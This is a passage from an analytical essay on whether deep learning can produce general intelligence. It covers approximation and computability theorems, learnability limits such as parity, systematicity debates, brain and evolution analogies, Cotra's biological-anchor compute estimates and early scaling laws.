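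The theorems that AI systems have since proved are hard to reconcile with the second prediction. The first prediction tests originary thought more directly. In February 2026 Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted Litt, a mathematician who had given three-to-one odds in a bet about AI and now expected to lose it. He wrote that he had underestimated even the existing models, although they were not yet as original as the best human mathematicians. He asked whether a language model could invent the notion of a scheme, the concept on which Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry around 1960. A model that regularly produced concepts of that quality would force Tsvi to lower his 0.4 substantially.

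## What mathematical theory says neural networks can represent and learn

Mathematicians can sometimes prove what a kind of system can or cannot do before anyone builds one, so a theorem could in principle make up for deep learning's lack of a track record in producing general intelligence. Several theorems show that neural networks can represent almost any behaviour. Critics argue, in one case with a formal proof, that neural networks lack the capacity for general intelligence or that training cannot reach it.

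### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. A function assigns an output to each input, and a continuous function's output never jumps when the input changes slightly. In the modern form of the theorem, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K and any tolerance ε above zero, there are some number of units and some weights A, b and C for which g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b) differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in K. The function σ, which every unit applies, can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

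The case of one input shows why this works. An S-shaped σ with a large weight acts as a step up at a chosen point. Subtracting a second unit that steps up slightly later leaves a plateau between the two points and almost nothing elsewhere. Enough narrow plateaus of the right heights will follow any continuous curve, like the bars of a histogram. However, the number of plateaus needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten plateaus per input, a function of two inputs takes 100, and a function of the 784 pixels in a small image of a digit takes 10⁷⁸⁴. Practical networks need far fewer units because they can exploit structure in images, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that other problems have such structure.

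In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but accept that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. They point out that the universal approximation theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training on finite data will find them. The theorem also covers a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the situations people face are open-ended. Applying it to intelligence presupposes that a stable function from situations to intelligent responses exists.

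Universal approximation is not unique to neural networks. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, and a large enough lookup table can too. Lookup tables are not considered a seed of general intelligence, so if deep learning has a propensity to produce it, that propensity must come from how networks learn.

### Turing-completeness

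A plain layered network does a fixed amount of computation on each input, while a person can think for as long as a problem requires. The usual standard for open-ended computation is Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Özkural (2018), in *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, puts Turing-completeness first among his requirements for general AI, because a learner that cannot represent a large share of possible programs will miss the patterns only those programs capture.

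In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs at the next step, can meet this standard. They stored a computer's memory in the digits of a single number. For example, take a pile of two bits with 1 on top and 0 beneath. Writing each 1 as the digit 3 and each 0 as the digit 1, in base four, turns the pile into 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To remove the top bit, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 1/4, the code for the remaining 0. Ordinary units can do this arithmetic, and two such piles are enough to simulate any computer. In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a similar result for the transformer.

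Both proofs assume numbers with unlimited digits and as many steps as the task needs. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, enough to store a pile of about twelve items. A real transformer has fixed precision and a fixed limit on the length of its text, so it has finitely many states and isn't strictly Turing-complete. A laptop isn't either, for the same reason, and a model that can write to files and read them back gets much the same practical benefit.

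Some proponents also argue from physics that, because the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system, some program, and therefore some network, would behave as a brain does. The claim that a computer can simulate any physical system is known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. That is a fair answer to anyone who proposes simulation as a practical route, but deep learning doesn't try to copy a brain particle by particle. Even if the principle is true, it shows only that suitable weights exist.

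### What training can find

The parity function shows that a small network for a task can exist and still be very hard to find. The input is a row of n switches, each on or off, of which only some matter. The output is 1 if an odd number of the relevant switches are on, and 0 otherwise. A tiny network can compute this. Let s be the number of relevant switches that are on, which a unit can count by giving each relevant switch a weight of 1 and the others 0. Let [z] be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With three relevant switches, three units that compute [s], [s − 1] and [s − 2] are enough, because [s] − 2[s − 1] + 2[s − 2] equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 when s is 0, 1, 2 and 3.

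Now suppose that nobody knows which switches matter, and a network must learn this from random settings labelled with the right answer. Gradient descent needs slightly better weights to produce a slightly smaller error. But any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all settings, so a network that has found 49 of 50 relevant switches still does no better than a coin toss. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved that the gradient barely depends on which switches are relevant. With n switches, the difference is typically proportional to 2^(−n/2). For 100 switches that is about 10⁻¹⁵, too small to detect amid the random variation between batches of examples. The problem isn't intrinsically hard, because solving simultaneous equations in odd-and-even arithmetic finds the relevant switches from little more than 100 examples.

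Richer training data can remove the difficulty. If each example also records whether the count is odd or even after each relevant switch, every step depends only on the previous step and one more switch. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that a transformer can learn parity efficiently from such intermediate steps. This helps explain why written-out reasoning has been so useful to language models. But whoever writes out the steps must already know which switches matter. Tsvi similarly worries that published mathematics may contain the answers but lack the steps that would make them learnable.

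### Symbols and systematic thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain thought and can at most describe the hardware on which a symbol system runs. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with an example. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and vice versa. A classical symbol system explains this because it represents the first thought as I(a, b, c), a relation with three slots, and whatever can build I(a, b, c) can also build I(b, c, a). A neural network need not represent Ann, Bill and the act of introducing as separate parts, so its design doesn't ensure that the two abilities come together.

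Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 conclusion is about explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the two never denied that a network could behave systematically. They imagine minds whose language has only four sentences. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but it wouldn't explain why every such mind has all four and never just three. For the seed argument, perfect behaviour would be enough. Even if the 1988 argument is sound, it is compatible with a trained network being a general intelligence, perhaps by implementing a symbol system.

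Whether training produces that behaviour is a separate question. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a transformer trained on many small artificial languages matched human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the same model struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range and made unsystematic errors even within it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack human-like compositionality, the ability to build new meanings from familiar parts. Lake and Baroni's network did one narrow task, turning invented words into strings of coloured discs, so its failures are weak evidence about models with far broader training.

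The best reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn comes from studies of the inner workings of large models. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B, an openly available LLM, picks up an abstract rule. For example, the model might see "lo ti lo", "ka bu ka" and then "fe zu", and have to supply the next word. In the early layers, some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry information between words) convert each word into a variable according to its relations with the others, so that "lo" and "ka" both become A. Heads in the middle layers predict that the next variable is A. Heads in the late layers then look up the word that A stands for in the current sequence, which is "fe". *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) identified three heads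 of the early kind in the first layer of another model. Copying their outputs between passages with different rules had the effect expected if they carried abstract symbols rather than particular words.

Gradient descent produced these mechanisms without anyone designing them, so it can build something like variables. This is evidence against the idea that trained networks have no symbols, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such mechanisms, or that they will work across as wide a range of cases as a person's.

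In *My argument against AGI*, a forum post addressed to the judges of a forecasting prize, Csaba Veres disputed a claim he attributes to the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that success in machine translation shows language isn't symbolic. Veres replied that the same inference would show that the programming language Python isn't symbolic, since networks now write good Python, even though people designed it as a symbol system. He concluded that success at a task is no evidence of the competence people use for it, and so gives no scientific reason to expect deep learning to reach general intelligence where earlier symbolic AI failed.

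The Python example refutes the inference from success to the nature of human thought, but the seed argument requires only that networks become able to do what people do, by whatever means. Writing good Python is some evidence that they can. Commenters on the post also pointed out that a brain is a network that somehow handles symbols. Veres answered that biological neurons work differently, and that back-propagation in particular is implausible in the brain, but he conceded that artificial networks can represent classical symbolic computation. The remaining dispute is over what training will find. Veres expected networks to struggle with planning, where examples are scarce, but GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 counts against that prediction.

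### Pearl's ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest is association, how likely Y is when we see X, written P(Y | X). The second is intervention, how likely Y is if we make X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). The highest is the counterfactual, whether Y would have happened if X had been different, given what did happen. Pearl argued in 2018 that deep learning systems are stuck on the lowest rung because they fit curves to observations, while human understanding depends on the upper two.

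Observation alone can't always reveal which of two things causes the other. For example, two lamps might each be on half the time and always match. Whether lamp A controls lamp B or B controls A, the observations will be the same, however long anyone watches. Someone who repeatedly turns on A by hand can tell the difference, because B will always light if A controls it, but only half the time if B controls A. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues have proved that observations almost never determine the effects of interventions without further assumptions.

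These results limit what any learner can infer from a given type of data, including a person who only observes. A deep learning system that acts gets data about interventions. AlphaZero made moves and trained on the results, and a coding system can change one line of a program and rerun the tests. Even a model that only reads can learn from reports of other people's experiments, although it can't check them. Pearl's argument gives a reason to doubt that passive prediction is enough, which matters most for the narrowest version of the scale reading, but it doesn't show that a trained network can't climb Pearl's ladder of causation.

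Counterfactual questions are hard for everyone. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody both takes the drug and goes without it. Doctors rule out the second possibility with a theory of how the drug works. The ladder doesn't settle whether networks can form such theories, which is the question Elton raised about good explanations.

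### Fixed interfaces and open worlds

Sublime's *The AI Race*, published in a peer-reviewed journal, bases its pessimism on the design of neural networks. It argues that a network's input and output layers are fixed, so an AI can't connect to systems it wasn't built for, and that changing the architecture means retraining from scratch. A language model's output layer is indeed fixed, but the text it produces can include programs or commands that other software can run. Retraining from scratch isn't always necessary either. In 2022, DeepMind's Flamingo added image input to a trained language model without changing its original weights.

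Sublime also objects that back-propagation needs an error with a derivative, which many worthwhile goals lack. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem. If a model gives its own output probability p and the output earns a reward R, training can follow the average of R · ∂(log p)/∂w. Only p needs a derivative, so R can be a yes or no from a proof checker. AlphaGo Zero, which Sublime praises, learned from wins and losses in much this way.

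The paper's remaining argument is that repeated rounds of training must yield smaller and smaller gains until improvement stops. It assumes this rather than deriving it, and only for a fixed architecture and a fixed problem. Proponents of scale enlarge the network as the data grows, and even if the gains shrink to nothing, performance could still end up above the human level. The paper also observed that AI came in separate families for games, images and conversation, and took this as proof that none was general. That observation is out of date, since single models now converse, read images and write software.

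Landgrebe and Smith base their impossibility claim on properties of the outside world. A process is ergodic if one long run has the same averages as many parallel runs. Many processes aren't, and they illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, and that no model trained on past data can therefore be adequate.

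But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a model will fail. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that the human brain responds adequately to such processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. If so, a physical system can cope with an unpredictable world. Their conclusion needs a further premise, that no trained model could do whatever the brain does, and that is the point in dispute. They predict that models will fail on sequences of words absent from their training material, but nearly every long request that people type into a chatbot is such a sequence.

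### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go furthest, with a formal proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources that any method needs grow so fast with the problem's size that large cases are hopeless.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that produces human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, though she is allowed to fail most of the time. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, a random choice succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|.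 Her program has to beat that by a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives sample inputs, each with a one-bit answer, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, which means that an efficient way to do it would also give efficient solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known ones. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's samples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best one clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise none would. Her method would therefore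 solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which nearly all complexity theorists believe is impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles a mind only under lenient testing. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the proof and this conclusion. The proof rules out a method that works on every source of data from which a computer can sample efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection.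 The same argument would then show that learning to classify those images is intractable, although networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also rule out learning to sort images into dark and bright. The proof supports only the weaker result that some simple functions can't be learned efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known in outline since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

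The proof could be repaired if human behaviour contained something at least as hard to learn as a hidden parity. Guerzhoy considers cryptographic hash functions, which a person can compute with pen and paper. They scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to learn them from inputs and outputs alone. But if the data also include the intermediate steps written on the paper, or the code for the algorithm, learning may become easy, as it does for parity.

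Guerzhoy adds that every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns over others. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, so a method succeeds where its bias suits the problem. This is why convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, do well on photographs. He grants that nobody may ever find a bias suited to general intelligence, but he knows of no proof that it can't be done.

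The proof does defeat one careless argument for the seed, which holds that general intelligence is only a matter of time because networks can represent any function, and enough data and computing power will find any function they can represent. Van Rooij and colleagues aimed the proof at claims that AGI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved those claims. Even a repaired version would not rule out every route to general intelligence, because it concerns imitating people. A system can do the tasks people do without acting as they would, as chess programs have done for decades.

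No known theorem proves or rules out that deep learning has a propensity to produce general intelligence. A proof either way would need an exact mathematical description of the situations a general intelligence must handle and the responses that count as good. Nobody has such a description, and the human brain is the only undisputed example of a system that handles those situations. A proof would also have to show whether gradient descent, with data that people can collect, reaches a network that gives good responses.

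## The brain and evolution as evidence

The human brain is a network of about 100 billion neurons joined by roughly 100 trillion connections, called synapses, whose strengths change as a person learns. It runs on about 20 watts. Since people are generally intelligent, at least one network of adjustable connections can produce general intelligence, as proponents of the seed argument expect deep learning to do.

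The brain shows that general intelligence is possible in some network. It counts in favour of deep learning only if trained networks share whatever makes the brain intelligent. Birds are proof that heavy things can fly, but the inventors who strapped on feathered wings had copied the wrong feature. The designers of neural networks borrowed little from the brain beyond units and connections.

### Cannell's universal learner

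Jacob Cannell, a blogger who writes on neuroscience and machine learning, argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that brains and trained networks work in the same way. In the picture of the mind he prefers, genes supply a general learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and the mind learns nearly everything else from experience. He contrasted this with a view popular among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs, mostly produced by evolution, for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates.

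The arithmetic partly supports him. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or one bit for about every 17,000 synapses. Genes could in principle specify every connection in a worm's brain, but not in a person's, so most of the adult wiring must come from general rules of growth and from experience.

His best evidence is that the same area of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, can evidently learn different functions. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues scanned blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes. These people processed the echoes mainly in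 what is usually visual cortex.

Trained networks also come to resemble the cortex in some ways. Networks that learn to classify photographs develop edge detectors in their first layers. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better its inner layers predicted the firing of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys looking at the same pictures. But Cannell himself reports that many different learning algorithms produce the cortex's features from suitable data, so the resemblance may come more from the pictures than from the learning algorithm.

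One commenter objected that the same specialised regions appear in the same places in nearly everyone, and that damage to one of them can cause a specific disability such as face blindness. Cannell replied that damage to a region would remove learned abilities just as it would inborn ones. His view gained support in the case of faces in 2017, when Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard reported that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face did not develop the face-selective patches that other monkeys have.

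The commenter also noticed that whenever an AI technique becomes fashionable, people in the field say the brain works that way, and a few years later the brain seems to work differently.

Even if Cannell is right about the cortex, a general learning procedure can't fully explain human intelligence. A chimpanzee's cortex has much the same plan as ours, with roughly a third as many neurons, but chimpanzees don't do algebra. The difference must come from the size of the network, some small change in its design, or language and culture. Supporters of the scale reading would choose size, but comparing the two species doesn't show which explanation is right.

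### Which difference could matter

The most discussed difference is the learning rule. Back-propagation uses each weight in both directions, but synapses carry signals mainly in one. Cannell conceded that neuroscientists had no agreed account of how the brain gets an equivalent result. He favoured target propagation, in which each layer receives a target for its activity. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* that the brain first settles into the activity it should have produced and then adjusts its synapses. In their simulations this rule learned from fewer examples than back-propagation and interfered less with earlier learning.

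This makes the learning rule a serious candidate for a missing cause, because LLMs have been weak at learning continually from a few examples. A person's synapses keep changing while she works on a problem, whereas an LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it relies on the text in its context to keep track of anything new.

Spiking is a weaker candidate. Neurons send brief, identical pulses instead of numbers, but a rate of pulses can stand for a number, so the pulses may matter more for saving energy than for thought. Individual neurons are also more complicated than artificial units. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed a network five to eight layers deep to imitate one cortical neuron. If single neurons compute that much, the brain does more computation than its number of synapses suggests. Matching it would then take more computing power, but this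 would not show that artificial networks lack some kind of computation the brain has.

The brain also has reward circuits beneath the cortex. Infants start with a few simple likes and dislikes, and experience builds on these, so that some adults come to enjoy bitter coffee. The basal ganglia help to select actions, and Cannell thinks they also route information between regions of the cortex, somewhat as a computer's processor does. Developers already train networks with rewards, which partly closes this gap between networks and brains, but nobody has shown that a score from a checker or a reward model does everything that human motivation does.

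Inborn structure is harder to dismiss. Many newborn mammals walk within hours. Cannell answers that small or short-lived animals rely more on instinct because they have less time to learn, and that human infants have very little of it. But even a little could be important. Engineers choose a network's architecture before training, and evolution shaped the brain's over several hundred million years. The genome is too small to list the synapses, but it is easily big enough to hold a few dozen design ideas that nobody has thought of.

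People born blind, deaf or without limbs become fully intelligent, so no particular sense or limb is essential to intelligence. They can all act on the world and perceive the results, and a deep learning system can too if its developers allow it.

### Evolution as a blind search

A second comparison likens training to evolution instead of childhood. Evolution eventually produced brains that can do physics by varying organisms and favouring those that left more offspring, without any understanding of intelligence. Gradient descent is also a search that involves no understanding of intelligence, so, the argument goes, it might succeed too.

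Gradient descent is the better-informed search of the two. In a network with n weights, a small random change typically changes performance by only about 1/√n as much as a gradient step of the same size, and half the time it makes things worse. With a billion weights, 1/√n is about one in 30,000. *Magna Alta Doctrina* (2021), a later essay by Cannell, adds that gradient descent is less likely to get stuck than it seems, because a network much larger than a task needs contains many partial solutions, and training can improve them all at once and strengthen the ones that work. This would not help with a problem like the hidden switches of the parity function, where a partial solution brings no improvement.

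Evolution's success is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that evolution produced it on their own planet, even if it almost never does so elsewhere. Our existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but is little evidence of how strongly it tends to. Other animals are better evidence. Crows, octopuses and mammals all learn new skills well, and they inherited little of that ability from a common ancestor, so evolution seems to produce capable learners fairly readily, though it has reached the human level only once.

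Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, rejects the analogy for a different reason. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he breaks it into three claims: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one; the outer algorithm does the real design work, so people don't understand what it has found; and the inner algorithm is the general intelligence, without further help from the outer one. He expects at most two of these to be true of AGI.

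Byrnes's main argument is from engineering practice. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed aeroplanes over many generations. People likewise invented every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks this is because automated search works best when its target is quick to run and very complicated. A program that labels photographs fits that description, but a learning algorithm takes weeks to run and rests on a few simple principles.

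He prefers to compare the genome to a programmer's source code, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult to the trained model. In this comparison, engineers take evolution's place. This helps the seed argument in one respect, because a human lifetime takes far less computing than evolution did. But it also means that someone has to write the right code, and evolution's success doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

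Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took nearly the opposite view in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She noted that gradient descent had existed for decades without becoming much better at learning from each example, and doubted that people would design a rule that learns as efficiently as humans do. She thought gradient descent would have to find such a learner inside a network, as evolution found one. Byrnes granted in 2021 that GPT-3 already did something like this across its layers, but doubted that it was the right kind of learning. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fits Cotra's expectation better than his.

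### A brain-like algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes later took a stronger position in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), arguing that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with about six layers. Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which explains most of human intelligence. The instructions for this algorithm fit into a genome that also has to describe the rest of the body, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of rival theories, but nobody knows how the algorithm works.

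He expects researchers to find the algorithm in perhaps 5 to 25 years and thinks it will need surprisingly little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train it to human level, using about a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, superintelligence would take at most about 30 more person-years of work. He doesn't defend the hardware estimate in the post, and he presents his view that LLMs will never reach superintelligence as a belief rather than a conclusion.

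It's unclear which reading of the seed argument this contradicts. Byrnes calls the missing algorithm a new paradigm, but the cortex as he describes it would probably fall within the boundary that *For the Record* draws around deep learning. If so, his view contradicts the scale reading and supports the extension reading.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite large rewards for finding it. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, but the example still shows that good ideas can take a very long time to find. The proof also lends some support to the successor reading, which Byrnes rejects because he expects LLMs to remain helpful tools, in the same class as a search engine.

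Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, was among the readers who disagreed with the post. He replied that a weak and wasteful version of any new method would come first, that developers would combine it with LLMs, and that the method would take time to pass through the human range of ability. He pointed out that the essentials of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, but that researchers still needed years to work them out. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks.

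Another reply argued that natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably made up of separate innovations, and engineers who found some of them should see partial results. Byrnes answered that partial results would not look impressive until they beat LLMs, which he expects only near the end. A third commenter supported him by pointing out that inventors improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in.

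The objection closest to the seed argument is that people may already have found the core. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several rival architectures perform about as well as the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that design details matter less than scale. Someone else replied that these architectures might all share a limit because they share an approach. Another reader, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and expected AGI to be an LLM with equivalents of the deeper brain regions attached. In reply to a similar suggestion, Byrnes has said that developers already know and use the other components, so the secret must be in the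 cortex.

None of these people can point to an experiment that would settle the matter. A detailed, tested theory of the cortex would settle it by showing whether deep learning already has the brain's algorithm.

### How much computing a mind takes

Cotra's 2020 report quantified these comparisons. She estimated how much computing each biological process used, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and asked when people could afford as much for one training run. In the post that released the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called the numbers "very much in flux". They are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain the best-known attempt to use the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing general intelligence requires.

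Cotra's central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The lifetime anchor in her forecast is much higher. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives a starting figure of about 10²⁷ and a final median of about 10²⁸. The additional factor of 10,000 comes from judgement about engineering rather than measurements of the brain. The summary lists two reasons for raising the estimate. Things that people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and a low figure would have implied that AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of being transformative.

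To estimate evolution's computation, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. A worm with some 7,000 synapses does about 10⁴ FLOP a second, if each synapse computes about as much as a human one. Neurons have existed for perhaps 600 million years, or 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these gives about 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to her estimate of 10⁴¹. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10⁴⁵, which doesn't match Cotra's report.

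She placed networks about as powerful as a brain between these two extremes. The training they need depends on the "horizon", the length of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has helped. The training computation is F × H × K·P^α, where F is the computation per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, P is the number of weights, and K·P^α is the number of horizons of experience a network of that size needs. Her example was a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. With F = 10¹¹, H = 3,600, P = 3 × 10⁹, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. GPT-4's training used about that much computation in 2022.

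| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, with allowances | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
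| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. All the figures assume the algorithms of 2020. The combined forecast put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, with an 8% chance before 2030. Byrnes thought the lifetime anchor deserved far more than 5%. Cotra had marked it down partly because it didn't fit the amount of training that existing networks need. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) replies that this mismatch is no evidence about an algorithm that works differently.

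According to Astral Codex Ten, her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the computing needed for a given result fell about threefold a year. When a later analyst put the measured trends into a successor to her model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

Training runs have far exceeded the bare lifetime figure. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, a tenth of a lifetime. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, and GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. Developers seldom publish totals for their newest models, but the computing used in the largest runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Extending that trend to 2026 gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP starting from GPT-3 and about 3 × 10²⁷ starting from GPT-4, so the largest runs probably use between 200 and 3,000 lifetimes of computing. That is still below Cotra's adjusted figure of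 10²⁸, but her figure assumed 2020 algorithms. After six years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, one operation does as much as about 700 did in 2020. If those gains carry over, the largest runs have passed the adjusted figure too.

AI then improved rapidly, from chatbots to systems that write software and prove theorems, but no system is universally accepted as generally intelligent. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can say that the anchor was roughly right. For everyone else, the result weakens the idea that a brain's worth of computing is enough with whatever algorithm is available. If a person uses close to 10²⁴ FLOP, computing power is no longer the bottleneck, and whatever is still missing must be in the learning rule, the starting structure or the experience. This fits Byrnes's view and the extension reading equally well. Supporters of the scale reading can reply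 that they never expected machines to learn as efficiently as children, and that more computing can make up the difference.

The brain doesn't show how much more compute would be needed. The evolution anchor looks like an upper limit, since that much search did produce a general intelligence once. But if the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, they would need about another 25 years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP. That figure covers only the animals' nervous systems, and repeating the search would also require simulating the world they lived in.

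## Experiments on scale

Experiments can show what a developer would gain from ten times more computing power, which comparing a network with a brain can't. Since 2020 researchers have measured how a language model's error falls as they add computing power, text and weights. The resulting formulas, called scaling laws, are the strongest support for the claim that the seed argument's conditions have been identified. The original experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still use formulas of the same kind to plan training runs.

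### What the scaling laws measure

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They varied the number of weights from 768 to 1.5 billion, and the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (fragments of words). They also varied the network's shape and the length of the passages. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −log p over text the model had not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

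The loss followed a simple curve in each quantity when the other two were plentiful. N_c, D_c and C_c are constants fitted to the data.

| Quantity | Loss | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, N | (N_c/N)^0.076 | Loss falls 16% |
| Tokens of text, D | (D_c/D)^0.095 | Loss falls 20% |
| Computing power, C | (C_c/C)^0.050 | Loss falls 11% |

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. If a model's loss is 2, it falls to about 1.78, and the typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 13.5% to 16.8%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. The gains are small but dependable, as the curves held over more than six powers of ten with no sign of bending. The network's shape hardly mattered, which fits the scale reading because it suggests that scaling up helps more than redesigning the network.

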